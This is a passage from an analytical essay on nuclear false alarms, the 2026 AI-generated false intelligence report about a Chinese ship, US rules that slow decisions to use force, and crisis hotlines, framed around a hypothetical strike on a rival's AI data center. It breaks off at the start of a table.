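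Bomber crews ran to their aircraft and started the engines, and the president's command post taxied into position. The satellites and radars again showed nothing unusual. The changing missile count also suggested a false alarm. According to The Black Vault's *False nuclear attack warning June 3 1980*, the screens went from 2 missiles to 0 to 200, which would be unlikely in a real attack. The Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after officers had already found the warning to be false, and stayed up for several hours. The alarm recurred on June 6, while NORAD was running its computers to find the cause.

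The Pentagon traced the fault to a 46-cent chip, though Defense Secretary Harold Brown told Carter that NORAD couldn't make the chip fail again in tests. This time the Pentagon made more changes. NORAD got its separate test computer, and the three command posts kept a telephone conference open. Forces could take only precautions until NORAD's commander determined that the country was under attack.

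Brown warned Carter to expect another false alert someday, but assured him that "human safeguards" left no chance of an irreversible step. Scott Sagan, a Stanford political scientist, was less confident. He argued that defense officials blamed a cheap chip or a careless individual because they didn't want to admit they had designed parts of the system badly. He also thought a Soviet missile test at the wrong moment or a political crisis could have made the same alarms far more dangerous.

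The precautions could also frighten the other side. Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote to Carter that the 1979 alert was "fraught with a tremendous danger". In 1980 reporters asked whether Soviet officers might raise their own alert if they saw American bombers preparing to fly. A Pentagon official could only express hope that Soviet safeguards were as good as American ones.

### Petrov's five missiles and the Norwegian rocket

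Just after midnight on September 26, 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet warning center south of Moscow when a new satellite system showed a missile launch from the United States. It then showed four more. Missiles from American silos would have taken about half an hour to arrive, but Petrov had to tell his superiors within minutes whether the warning was real. Soviet radars could not yet have detected any missiles, which would still have been below the horizon.

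Petrov reported the alert as a false alarm. He reasoned that the United States would start a war with hundreds of missiles, not five, and he didn't fully trust the new system. He later said he had been about half sure. The radars later detected nothing, and investigators concluded that the satellites had registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as the flames of missiles.

Petrov's judgment rested on the assumption that an American first strike would be large. Soviet planners, however, feared a small, sudden strike on the leadership, meant to prevent retaliation, and later built a partly automatic launch system, Perimeter, to guard against it. Petrov was right that the satellite warning was false, but his reasoning would have failed against an enemy that planned such a strike.

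His alarm also came at a tense time. Three weeks earlier, Soviet fighters had shot down a South Korean airliner. Since 1981 the KGB's "main objective" had been not to miss preparations for a nuclear attack, according to a speech by Yuri Andropov, its chairman at the time and the country's leader by 1983 (National Security Archive, 2018). In 1990 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, which had pushed for Team B in the 1970s, concluded in a secret review that the United States might inadvertently have put relations with the Soviet Union on "a hair trigger" in 1983 (The World, *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983*, 2015).

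Admirers often credit Petrov with preventing a nuclear war. Russia's mission to the United Nations said in 2006 that nobody could have ordered a launch based on a single warning system. If so, radar checks would probably have prevented a launch even if he had reported the alarm as real. But the mission was describing the procedure on paper, and a warning marked genuine would have reached leaders who already expected an attack.

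The alarm of January 25, 1995 reached a higher level of command. Norwegian and American scientists launched a large research rocket from Norway's coast to study the northern lights, and Russian radar operators saw what looked like a missile from an American submarine. Such a missile could have reached Moscow in about ten minutes. The scientists had told Russia about the launch weeks before, but the notice hadn't reached the operators. Officers activated the case that President Boris Yeltsin would use to authorize a nuclear launch, and he consulted his military chiefs. The Russians checked the alarm by continuing to track the rocket, and within minutes the radar showed it heading out to sea, away from Russia.

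Yeltsin announced the next day that he had used the case for the first time. He was then under heavy criticism for the war in Chechnya, and some observers suspected that he wanted to look strong. The Cold War was over, so he had little reason to expect an attack. An identical track in September 1983 could have looked much more threatening.

### What a second sensor adds

Invented figures show why a second sensor and a calm political climate matter so much. Suppose the chance of a real attack on any night is 1 in 100,000. A satellite system raises the alarm for 99 percent of real attacks, but also on one quiet night in 1,000. When the alarm sounds, the probability of an attack is still only about 1 percent, because quiet nights far outnumber attacks. If an independent radar of the same quality also shows missiles, the probability rises to about 91 percent. If the radar shows nothing, it falls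 to about 1 in 10,000.

During a crisis, officers might reasonably start with a 1 in 1,000 chance of an attack. The first alarm then raises the probability to about 50 percent, and a radar that detects nothing lowers it only to 1 percent. The same equipment therefore gives much weaker protection when tension is high, which supports Sagan's criticism.

The second sensor also has to be independent. In 1979 three command posts saw the same false attack because all three were reading the output of one computer, so their agreement added no evidence. A second team of analysts that copies the first adds none either. The satellites and radars were useful because the computer fault hadn't affected them.

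In the hypothetical data center case, one product launch could explain every clue. A useful second sensor would measure something that a launch and a secret project would affect differently, such as the number of customers who connect to the building.

### The Chinese ship, 2026

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, American forces prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of a false intelligence report written with AI. The report identified the ship's cargo as components of a nuclear weapons program, and military planes were already in the air. Lillis and Cohen (2026) reported the incident for CNN in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, citing four people familiar with it. One source called the intelligence report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war."

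The error began when an analyst at Special Operations Command Pacific asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepts and wrongly identified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report. Schuler (2026) writes in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* that the familiar format apparently made the claim look like conventional analysis. Readers normally assume from that format that a person has weighed the sources.

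Officials caught the mistake just before the planned operation, when they looked more closely at the report and discovered how the analyst had produced it. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* credits an analyst with the discovery, but the CNN passage it summarizes credits the officials who examined the analyst's work. The officials had no second sensor like those at NORAD, and CNN could not learn what the ship was carrying. Asking where the claim came from was enough to show that it had no good basis.

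Anyone who received the report could have asked that question days earlier, in a few minutes. Asking it is a good way to catch invented facts, but it rarely catches bad inferences from real evidence. In the data center case, it would expose a "breakthrough" message that a chatbot had made up, but it wouldn't explain a real rise in power use.

The published accounts don't mention any rule the military changed because of the incident. According to IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026), three senior Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, within days of the story. They wanted inspectors general, the departments' internal watchdogs, to investigate with unrestricted access, and argued that no intelligence report sent to others should contain errors made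 by AI. They also objected that the administration had revoked a national security memorandum on AI and treated rules as an obstacle to adopting AI.

Hegseth's strategy of January 2026 promised to "unleash experimentation" and give AI tools to three million personnel. Schuler, citing CNN, writes that military and intelligence organizations use different systems with different safety procedures and have no single standard for verifying AI output. So the next false report may or may not reach a careful reader.

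The case also weakens Brown's confidence in human safeguards. Biddle (2026) points out in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* that the model misled the military under direct human supervision. A person asked the question, accepted the answer and sent it on. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* argues that AI in intelligence and warning systems may give leaders false confidence in their information, a danger that remains even if people make every launch decision.

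| Alarm | Time available | What exposed the error | How far it went |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 1979, simulated attack on live screens | 25 to 30 minutes of warning, a few for the president | Satellites and radars showed no launches | Ten fighters and a command plane in the air |
| June 1980, faulty chip | Probably under ten minutes | The same sensors, and numbers that made no sense | Bomber engines running |
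| September 1983, sunlight on clouds | About half an hour to impact, minutes for Petrov | His judgment, then radar | His superiors, who heard that it was false |
| January 1995, research rocket | About ten minutes | Radar tracked it out to sea | President Yeltsin |
| Spring 2026, Chinese ship | Probably days | Officials asked how the analyst had reached the conclusion | Boarding party ready, planes in the air |

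The ship alarm allowed the most time, yet it came closest to the use of force.

### The alarms nobody hears about

We can't tell from these cases how often such checks work, because governments choose what to disclose and take years to do it. The public learned about the alarm of May 28, 1980 only in 2012. The review of the 1983 war scare came out in 2015, after a 12-year fight by the National Security Archive, and Petrov's story became public in the 1990s. Marshal Shulman, a State Department adviser, wrote in 1979 that such false alerts were "not a rare occurrence" and that the complacency about them disturbed him. Bruce Blair, a specialist in nuclear command, found that warning systems kept failing after 1980, though without setting off alerts.

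The missing cases could change the conclusion in either direction. Staff may catch hundreds of routine errors within seconds and never report them, which would make the procedures look better. Other missing cases may have come closer to disaster than any of the alarms above.

Every nuclear false alarm available for study is one that people survived, because ordinary research would not be possible after a full nuclear war. This would be true whether the procedures for handling alarms were excellent or merely lucky. Procedures that failed in 53 percent of serious alarms would still get through four in a row about one time in twenty, so four survivals can't rule out a failure rate that high. By the same standard, a hundred serious alarms without a disaster would rule out failure rates above about 3 percent, but only if the alarms were all equally dangerous, and the real ones were not.

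A single case can also involve both luck and procedure. NORAD's rule of comparing its screens with its sensors is procedure, but it was luck that the 1979 alarm came on a quiet night without a Soviet missile test. It was also luck that a skeptical officer was on duty in 1983. A test for luck is whether the outcome would have changed if someone else had been on shift. By that test, the American alarms seem to have depended less on luck than Petrov's did, and the ship case looks worst because no standard required anyone to check again.

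Conventional forces have sometimes failed to catch a false alarm in time. In July 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner about seven minutes after it took off, killing 290 people. The ship's system had correctly recorded the aircraft as climbing, but the crew, under pressure, misread the data and believed that a fighter was diving toward them.

Unlike the error about the ship, the error behind the 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran, was not caught in time. The senators cited reports that an AI targeting system had relied on outdated map data. In The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, Jack Shanahan, a retired general who ran an early Pentagon AI program, says a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He adds that military targeting had declined as a career over two decades, and that by 2017 he could barely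 find people to do it. Checks require trained people, and an organization may adopt AI just when it has run out of them.

One of CNN's sources said AI errors like the one about the ship were not isolated, according to a newsletter that Sommer (2026) reposted. The senators asked the inspectors to look for other failures that nobody had disclosed. A count of caught and uncaught errors would be more useful than any single dramatic case because it would give an error rate for reports analysts write with AI.

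### Who sets the deadline

A missile's distance and speed determine how long officers have to check an alarm, and they can't extend that time. A false alarm becomes clear within half an hour, when nothing lands. Waiting also produces evidence, because radars will detect real missiles as they rise over the horizon. Early in the 1995 alarm, watching for a few more minutes had the fewest drawbacks of any option and provided the most information.

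The time available to check a warning about a rival's AI project depends on the would-be attacker's own estimate of when the rival will finish, whereas the time to check a missile warning is limited by the missile's flight time. Analysts who are wrong about the project are probably wrong about when it will finish too.

In the earlier example, an independent review was worth waiting for as long as the chance of losing the option to strike in the meantime stayed below about 47 percent. If analysts think there is a 10 percent chance each month that the option will disappear, the review can take almost six months. At 20 percent a month it must finish in under three months, and at 50 percent in under one. Overestimating the rival's speed therefore makes the threat look worse and leaves less time to discover the mistake.

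The ship case suggests that officials can also fail to use the time they have. Cargo ships are slow, and American forces could have followed this one while someone checked the report. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) notes that CNN gave no destination, so a port call may have limited the time available. Even then, officials would have had days to ask a question that took minutes.

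Analysts learn less by waiting when the suspected threat is an AI project rather than a missile attack. Radar can detect an incoming missile but not a finished model, and another month of satellite images may show nothing new. Extra time helps only if analysts have agreed beforehand on which indicators to watch for.

NORAD's officers had also seen enough false warnings to doubt a sudden attack outside a crisis. Nobody has a comparable record of false alarms about secret AI projects, so a first alarming estimate would reach officials who had never seen such an estimate proved wrong. A mistaken strike might not be discovered, either. In 1979 the missiles on NORAD's screens never arrived, which proved the warning false, but a bombed data center leaves little evidence of what its owners were doing there, and the attacker could go on believing that it had acted just in time.

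## Rules that slow a decision to use force

Officials had days to check the false report about the Chinese ship, but they looked closely only when planes were in the air. Rules such as mandatory delays and reviews are meant to make officials stop and check sooner. The United States has several such rules, but most either take effect after an attack or require confirming who gave the order. Few require anyone to check whether the intelligence is right.

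### American rules and when they act

The best-known limit is the War Powers Resolution of 1973. Under it, a president may start military action without approval but must notify Congress within 48 hours and stop within 60 days unless lawmakers agree to continue, according to CBS News' *Trump tells Congress "hostilities" with Iran have "terminated"*. OPB's *Republicans say they will defer to Trump on Iran war* (2026) reports that the president can take 30 more days to withdraw forces safely.

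Both deadlines start only after an attack has begun. The US bombing of Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, the closest precedent for bombing a data center, took one night. The Congressional Research Service's *War Powers Issues* (2025) notes that some members of Congress questioned the president's authority, but by then the raid was over and they could only object.

The 2026 war with Iran tested the War Powers Resolution's 60-day limit. The administration reported to Congress on March 2, so the limit expired on May 1. That day President Trump wrote to Congress that the hostilities had "terminated" because the two sides hadn't exchanged fire since April 7. Democrats answered that the United States was still blockading Iran, according to Axios' *Trump declares hostilities with Iran "terminated"* (2026). Just Security's *What the Iran War Reveals About the War Powers Resolution* argues that a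 ceasefire doesn't stop the clock. At a Brookings panel, the lawyer Tess Bridgeman called the resolution a backstop for when a president has failed to ask Congress before going to war.

Covert action, meaning an operation abroad in which a government intends to hide its role, is subject to a stronger check. The US president must approve each operation in a written finding that explains why it is necessary. In an emergency the finding can be written up to 48 hours after the decision, but it can't authorize something that has already happened. The president must also inform the congressional intelligence committees, normally beforehand, but can limit the notice to eight congressional leaders, none of whom can veto the operation.

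The CIA would need a finding to sabotage a rival's data center, but the military might not. The U.S. Code section *Authorities concerning military cyber operations* classes secret military operations in cyberspace as "traditional military activity", which the covert action law exempts from its requirement for a finding. Congress has also affirmed that the military may conduct cyber operations "short of hostilities", so the War Powers Resolution probably wouldn't apply either.

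A separate section of the U.S. Code requires the defense secretary to tell the congressional defense committees about a "sensitive" cyber operation within 48 hours after it takes place. The definition covers operations against a country that the United States is not openly fighting, if they carry a medium or high risk of side effects, political retaliation or unwanted detection. Ali (2019) argued in *The Bloody Nose* that this requirement would not change the oversight of cyber operations that prepare the way for a conventional attack.

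### Who approves a cyber operation

Presidents have set the rules on prior approval by directive. President Obama's 2012 directive, *U.S. Cyber Operations Policy*, which Edward Snowden leaked in 2013, required specific presidential approval for any cyber operation likely to have significant consequences, such as deaths, serious damage to property or significant retaliation. Sabotage of a rival's leading AI project would almost certainly have met that test. However, the head of the agency that wanted to act decided whether an operation met it.

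The directive also required the government to make "all reasonable efforts" before an operation to find out who owned the target, where it was, and whom the operation might affect. In the hypothetical data center case, that would have meant learning which hospitals or banks used the same building.

In 2018 President Trump replaced the directive with a classified one, National Security Presidential Memorandum 13. The old process had required the Defense Department, the State Department and others to agree. The new one let the president delegate defined powers to the defense secretary for urgent operations, according to *President Biden’s Policy Changes for Offensive Cyber Operations* (Lin, 2022). The Washington Post, quoted by PJ Media (2018), reported that the military no longer needed lengthy approval for operations that would not count as a "use of force", kill people, destroy property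 or do serious economic damage.

MeriTalk reports that Congress waited more than 17 months to see the memorandum. After reading it, Representative Jim Langevin said he was more confident that it contained the necessary checks. But until 2022 the Pentagon could override the State Department's objection without explaining why or telling the White House. Lin describes a revision under President Biden that required the Pentagon to keep the State Department and the White House informed of its reasons. DiMolfetta reports in *Trump admin to revisit bedrock cyber policies as it implements new strategy* that the second Trump administration planned to re-examine the 2018 rules.

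Secretly corrupting a training run might fall on either side of the 2018 line, because it would kill nobody and break nothing physical but could waste a billion dollars of computing. Lin thinks most cyber operations don't need the president's approval, but wants the government to publish clearer rules on which do. He would require approval for any operation likely to affect a rival's nuclear command system. The government could also require it for attacks on a rival's most advanced AI projects.

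### Checks on the target and on the order

Before a physical attack, military analysts confirm what the target is and estimate the harm to civilians, and a military lawyer advises the commander on whether the attack would be lawful. Target review mainly checks facts about the building, so it might establish that a data center belongs to the suspected company without establishing that the company is close to developing a dangerous system.

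The two-person rule in nuclear forces prevents unauthorized launches by requiring at least two officers to act together to launch a missile. But the president needs nobody's agreement to order a launch. The officers check only that the order is genuine, so the rule would not stop a president who acted on a bad estimate.

| Brake | When it acts | Bombing a data center | Sabotaging one by cyber means |
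|---|---|---|---|
| War Powers Resolution | After force begins | A report within 48 hours; a single raid ends long before day 60 | Probably doesn't apply |
| Presidential finding | Before | Applies only if the government means to hide its role | Applies to the CIA, usually not to the military |
| Cyber approval rules | Before | Don't apply | Apply; the president or the defense secretary decides, depending on the expected effects |
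| Notice of sensitive cyber operations | Within 48 hours after | Doesn't apply | Applies to the military |
| Target and legal review | Before | Applies | Applies |
| Two-person rule | At launch | Applies only to nuclear weapons | Doesn't apply |

### Consent from parliament

Germany's main political check on the use of force comes beforehand. Under a 2005 law, the government needs the Bundestag's approval to send armed forces into action abroad. In an emergency it can act first, but it must then seek approval and withdraw the forces if parliament refuses.

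Britain has only a convention that the House of Commons debates military action beforehand. In August 2013 the Commons voted by 285 to 272 against joining an attack on Syria, whose government had used chemical weapons. Obama, who had been preparing to strike, then decided to ask Congress for approval. During the delay Russia proposed that Syria give up its chemical weapons, and Syria surrendered a declared stockpile of about 1,300 tons. But it kept some and used sarin again in 2017. In 2018 the British government joined in bombing Syria without a Commons vote.

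A public debate would be a poor way to review a planned attack on an AI project, because the rival could follow it too. The German system could adapt more easily if a small committee met in secret, but a law written for sending soldiers abroad is poorly suited to cyber sabotage.

### October 1962

On October 16, 1962, President Kennedy learned that a reconnaissance plane had photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites under construction in Cuba. He met in secret with about a dozen advisers. Most of them expected to bomb the sites, and Kennedy said that day that the United States was going to "take out these missiles."

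Over the following days the advisers split into groups, wrote out the case for each option and criticized one another's drafts. Some, including the president's brother Robert, compared a surprise attack to Pearl Harbor. Others worried about Soviet retaliation against Berlin. On October 21 General Walter Sweeney, whose aircraft would have carried out the raid, told Kennedy that even under the best conditions it would destroy only about 90 percent of the known missiles. By then Kennedy had settled on a naval blockade, which he announced the next day. On October 28 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to withdraw the missiles. In return, Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba and secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey.

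The intelligence estimate was right about the missiles, so the delay didn't prevent a mistaken strike in the sense used here. It did give the advisers time to correct their expectations of what an attack would achieve and how the Soviet Union would respond. But they still thought there were roughly 10,000 Soviet troops in Cuba, when there were more than 40,000, armed with short-range nuclear weapons that could have hit an American invasion force. The United States learned of those weapons only about thirty years later.

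In December 1962, Kennedy said that he would probably have chosen less prudently in the Cuban missile crisis if he had had to act in the first 24 hours. No law made him wait. He could wait because the Soviets didn't know that he had found their missiles, but some of the missiles became ready to fire while his advisers talked.

### Al-Shifa, 1998

On August 7, 1998, al-Qaeda bombed the American embassies in Kenya and Tanzania, killing 224 people. Thirteen days later, American cruise missiles hit al-Qaeda camps in Afghanistan and the al-Shifa pharmaceutical plant in Khartoum, Sudan. The Clinton administration said the plant had links to Osama bin Laden and to the production of VX, a nerve agent.

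The main physical evidence was a soil sample that an agent working for the CIA had collected near the plant months earlier. Laboratory tests found EMPTA, a chemical used to make VX. Analysts relied on this one sample and on the agent's account of where it came from, and a second sample would have tested both.

Only a handful of officials took part in the planning. Mary McCarthy, the senior intelligence official on the National Security Council staff, knew of it. On August 11, nine days before the attack, she wrote to Sandy Berger, the national security adviser, that the government needed much better intelligence on the plant before it seriously considered any options. She also called the link to bin Laden uncertain. No rule required anyone to resolve her doubts before the attack. Afterward, analysts at the State Department's intelligence bureau began a paper questioning the evidence, but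 their superiors stopped it.

Later findings weakened the case. Officials had said the plant made no medicines, but it made many, for people and for animals. The government also hadn't known that a businessman named Salah Idris had bought the plant that March, and it froze his assets, then released them in 1999 after he sued. A chemist found no EMPTA at the site, but the chemist was working for Idris's lawyers and did the test after the explosions. The 9/11 Commission reported in 2004 that no independent evidence had emerged to support the CIA's assessment, though Clinton and his senior advisers still defended it.

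Berger told the commission that he had thought about what would happen if the United States spared the plant and terrorists released nerve gas in the New York subway two weeks later. That fear was reasonable, but it was also a reason to get another soil sample. The United States chose the date of the strike based on intelligence that al-Qaeda leaders would gather at an Afghan camp around August 20. The plant would still have been there the following week, after the gathering had ended.

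Kennedy and Clinton both consulted only a small group, so secrecy doesn't explain the difference between the two decisions. In 1962 the people who objected to an air strike took part in the discussions for days and could answer its supporters. In 1998 the clearest written objection went to one official, and the target stayed on the list.

### The school in Minab, 2026

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, an American missile hit an elementary school in the southern town of Minab. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults died. The building had once been part of the Revolutionary Guard base next door. The New York Times (2026) reported that a preliminary military inquiry found the United States responsible, and that officers had worked out the target's coordinates using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency. By July the administration had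 not directly accepted blame, according to the Associated Press (2026).

Cohen reports in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that military databases had flagged the intelligence on possible Iranian targets as severely out of date. Senior commanders bypassed the flags and approved the strikes. Two of Cohen's sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets at the start of the war. The Decoder also relays reporting that the military missed a note identifying the site as a school.

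So there was a warning, and commanders could override it without anyone else's consent. The war also began in a hurry. According to RUSI's *Missing Intelligence*, the CIA had located Iran's leader, Ali Khamenei, and that intelligence was decisive in the choice to strike immediately. Khamenei could have moved within hours. As in 1998, the need to hit a target that might move probably set the timetable for hitting a fixed one, in this case the base at Minab.

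The military has been slow to learn from the error. By early July, DIA analysts had not begun the standard last stage of review, in which they study all the intelligence on a strike. One of Cohen's sources attributed the delay to leaders' memory of 2025, when a DIA assessment contradicted Trump's claim to have obliterated Iran's nuclear program. A US official said instead that an independent investigation had replaced the review. The investigator submitted a first version in April, but in October Pentagon officials planned to withhold the findings until after the midterm elections, according to Bloomberg reporting relayed by DeCamp (2026) in *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms*.

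### The case against a mandatory delay

The attack on Khamenei is the best recent argument against a fixed waiting period, since a week's delay would almost certainly have lost the chance to strike him. A data center can't move, but a company can quickly copy a finished model to another site, and bombing the building would then achieve little. Waiting can also defeat cyber sabotage, because hackers may need months to get into a network and a routine software update can shut them out.

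Delay also gives more people time to leak the plan. By the weekend before Kennedy's speech, reporters at the New York Times and the Washington Post had worked out much of the story, and the papers held it back at his request. Few governments could count on the press to do that now. A rival that learned of an attack could move its equipment, strengthen its air defenses or strike first.

If the rule were published, the rival would also know how long it had. If the law required 14 days between an estimate and an attack, a company that discovered it was under suspicion could try to finish its project in that time. Keeping the rule secret would avoid this, but a secret rule would not reassure the rival.

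In the United States, a delay required by Congress also faces a constitutional objection. Presidents of both parties have claimed the power to use limited force without Congress, and a president who called a threat urgent might ignore the rule. Presidents can avoid this dispute by imposing a delay on their own administration, but the next president can cancel it, as Trump did with Obama's cyber directive.

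### Reversible steps and a second signature

A government can use the waiting period for measures that it can reverse. The blockade of Cuba gave Khrushchev time to respond and left Kennedy free to bomb the missiles later. Against an AI project, a government could restrict chip sales, cut off the project's access to foreign cloud computing, publicly accuse the rival, or move forces into position. All of these would be easier to reverse than a strike if the rival turned out to be only launching a product.

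Reversible steps can still be dangerous. On October 27, 1962, American ships enforcing the blockade of Cuba dropped small explosive charges to make a Soviet submarine surface. By one crew member's account, its exhausted captain thought war had begun and wanted to ready a nuclear torpedo. Reversible steps also reveal the government's suspicion, so they work best when surprise matters little.

The other reply is to let a named second official waive the delay. This official should be outside the operation's chain of command and see the same intelligence as the people who want to act. The waiver should include a written explanation of what the government would lose by waiting, and somebody should report it to the congressional intelligence committees. The official might be afraid to refuse a waiver, since a president can dismiss almost anyone in the executive branch, but a written reason would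 at least make an empty excuse easier to identify later.

A waiver should cover one target at a time. The gathering in Afghanistan would then have justified an immediate attack on the camp but not on al-Shifa. Wars with thousands of targets need a simpler version, in which the second official has to sign only when a database flags the intelligence as old or disputed. At Minab, one more person would then have read the warning before anyone set it aside.

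The delay should depend on how long it would take to get more evidence. For al-Shifa, that was the time needed to collect and test more soil. For a data center, it might be the time needed to learn whether customer traffic rises after a product launch. The delay can start when analysts finish the estimate, so that the review takes place while forces prepare.

Sabotage needs a delay at a different point, because spies who are already inside a network can also damage it. American law counts "preparation of the environment" among the military's permitted cyber operations. A delay that applied only to breaking in would come long before anyone proposed an attack, so it should apply to the order to use that access to cause damage. The agency could keep watching the project during the delay, though the rival might discover the intrusion and take it for the start of an attack.

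## Asking the rival: hotlines and requests for clarification

During a delay before a strike, asking the rival for clarification may be the quickest way to learn about its project. A rival with a dangerous project will lie, so the question is worth asking only if the asker can test the answer.

Washington and Moscow have had a direct line for such exchanges since 1963, and later channels that carried routine notices worked well. But in several sudden incidents, the government that knew the explanation kept quiet for a day or more. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. Officials have said each government would use it to report its own accidents, which is different from asking about the other's projects.

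### When an answer is evidence

A bare denial provides no evidence, because the owner of a dangerous project would issue the same one. In the hypothetical data center case, the probability of a real threat stays at 70 percent after the rival says "we are not building a weapon." An answer is evidence only if it is harder to give for a dangerous project than for a harmless one.

The watching government can check the rival's answer when it contains a claim that will soon prove true or false. If the rival says the company will launch a product on the 15th, the government can measure whether customer traffic to the building jumps that week, as it should if the answer is true.

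The rival can also agree to something that would be too disruptive for a dangerous project. For example, a cloud company could easily rent half the building's chips to foreign customers for three months, since that is its business, but doing so would stall a secret training run that needed all of them.

An answer may also contain a detail that the asker can compare with evidence the rival doesn't know about. For example, the rival might name the firm that supplied its chips and the month they arrived, when an intelligence agency already holds the purchase orders. Whether the answer matches the orders is good evidence of whether the rival is telling the truth on that point. On October 18, 1962, the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, assured Kennedy that Soviet aid to Cuba was purely defensive. Kennedy, who had seen photographs of the missile sites two days earlier, didn't reveal what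 he knew, but he learned that he couldn't rely on Gromyko's assurances.

The earlier example can be used to estimate the value of a testable answer. Suppose the owner of a harmless project gives an answer that checks out 70 percent of the time, and the owner of a dangerous one fakes such an answer 20 percent of the time. An answer that checks out lowers the probability of a threat from 70 to 40 percent, and the leader should wait. Any other outcome raises it to 86 percent. A leader who strikes only in the second case makes 9 mistaken strikes in 100 cases, compared with 30 for a leader who strikes at once, and the expected loss falls by 7.0. This is close to the gain of 8.8 from the independent review, and it requires only a message. But if harmless owners gave a good answer only 30 percent of the time and dangerous ones 10 percent, the gain would shrink to 2.6.

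Asking also has a drawback that those figures leave out. The rival learns which building worries the government that asked, and perhaps how that government noticed it. A rival with something to hide can then move the work or stage a product launch as cover. A government could hide which site worries it by asking regularly about many sites, including ones it doesn't suspect.

### The hotline and the agreements that followed

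During the Cuban missile crisis, Khrushchev's letter of October 26 proposing a way to end the standoff took about twelve hours to reach Washington in full. The next June, the two governments agreed to install a direct line, which opened on August 30, 1963. The line was a teletype, not the red telephone of popular image, so each side had a written text to translate and think about.

The Washington-Moscow hotline had its first serious use on June 5, 1967, when Israel attacked Egypt. The American terminal was in the Pentagon, and officers had to patch the first Soviet message through to the White House. President Johnson answered within about an hour, and the two sides exchanged some twenty messages in six days.

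Several of those messages contained claims that the recipient could check. Egypt accused American carrier planes of joining the Israeli attack. Johnson told the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that this was false and pointed out that Soviet intelligence knew where the carriers were. Soviet ships were following them, and Moscow didn't act on the accusation. When Israeli forces attacked the American ship Liberty by mistake on June 8, Johnson used the line to explain why American aircraft were suddenly flying toward Egypt, and Kosygin passed the explanation to Cairo. On June 10 Kosygin threatened military action if Israel didn't stop advancing in Syria. Johnson replied calmly over the hotline and moved the Sixth Fleet closer to the Syrian coast, where the Soviets could see it.

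In a 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents, the United States and the Soviet Union each promised to notify the other immediately of an accidental or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation, and of unidentified objects on its warning systems, if these could create a risk of nuclear war. Each also promised advance notice of missile launches toward the other's territory. Either side could ask the other for information about an unexplained nuclear incident when it thought this necessary to avert war.

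The weakness was that the government that had the accident decided whether it was serious enough to report. The published record contains no evidence that the United States notified Moscow about the simulated attack that appeared on NORAD's screens in November 1979. Brezhnev's letter of complaint came five days later, after newspapers had reported the incident. American officials could argue that the computer error created no risk of war because nobody had believed it for long, but Soviet officers who had watched American fighters take off might have disagreed.

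In 1987 the two governments agreed to open nuclear risk reduction centers in Washington and Moscow. Duty officers there exchange notices at all hours in fixed formats, which makes the messages quick to translate and hard to misread. Most notices are routine, and sending them keeps the equipment working and the staff in practice. The link kept working after relations collapsed over Ukraine. When Russia fired a new type of ballistic missile at the city of Dnipro in November 2024, it told the United States about half an hour beforehand. American satellites could check that notice within minutes, since they would show whether Russia had launched one missile or many.

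The centers have been less useful for handling accusations. In 2013 Washington and Moscow extended their use to cyber incidents, and in October 2016 the Obama administration used that channel to warn Russia about interference in the American election. Moscow's reply was noncommittal, and American agencies still believed that Russia was responsible. The United States had nothing to check the reply against, as it would have had with a missile launch.

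A notice also has to reach the people monitoring for attacks, and Norway's warning about its 1995 rocket never did. The United States and Russia later agreed to build a joint center in Moscow that would have closed this gap by having officers from both countries watch warning data side by side, but it never opened.

### Silence from Beijing and New Delhi

On April 1, 2001, a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane near the island of Hainan. The fighter's pilot died, and the damaged American plane landed on the island without permission. Chinese officials didn't return the American ambassador's calls for about twelve hours. A direct line between the two presidents had existed since 1998, but it played no part in resolving the dispute. Each government blamed the other's pilot, and China held the 24 American crew members for 11 days.

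In February 2023 a Chinese balloon crossed the United States. The American government raised the matter with Chinese diplomats on February 1, and two days later Beijing said publicly that the balloon was a civilian weather craft blown off course. American officials didn't believe this. After an American fighter shot the balloon down on February 4, the defense secretary, Lloyd Austin, asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, who refused the call. That September General Mark Milley, the top American military officer, said intelligence agencies had high confidence that the balloon had collected no intelligence over the country, and he thought high winds had probably pushed it there. Beijing may therefore have told the truth about the wind, but American officials couldn't rely on its statement, which also described a craft with surveillance equipment as a weather balloon.

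Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, quoted in AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026), says calls go unanswered because nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to the Americans until the top leaders have settled on a response, which may take days or longer, and junior officers have no authority to improvise. If she is right, silence from Beijing is weak evidence that a project is dangerous, and a leader who took it as a confession would be making a serious mistake. Suppose Beijing met questions about dangerous projects with silence 90 percent of the time and questions about harmless ones with silence 80 percent of the time. Silence would then raise the probability of a threat from 70 percent to only 72 percent.

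India's silence in 2022 is harder to excuse. On March 9 an unarmed Indian cruise missile flew more than 100 kilometers into Pakistan and crashed, damaging property but killing nobody. The two countries' military operations chiefs have a hotline, but India didn't use it to explain. Pakistan announced the crash the next day, and India admitted only on March 11 that it had fired the missile by accident during maintenance. Pakistan didn't retaliate, which suggests it more or less believed India, but it called the explanation inadequate and demanded a joint investigation. In August India dismissed three air force officers. The dismissals were more convincing than the March statement because India gave something up, but they came five months late.

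| Event | Channel | Speed | Was the answer believed? |
|---|---|---|---|
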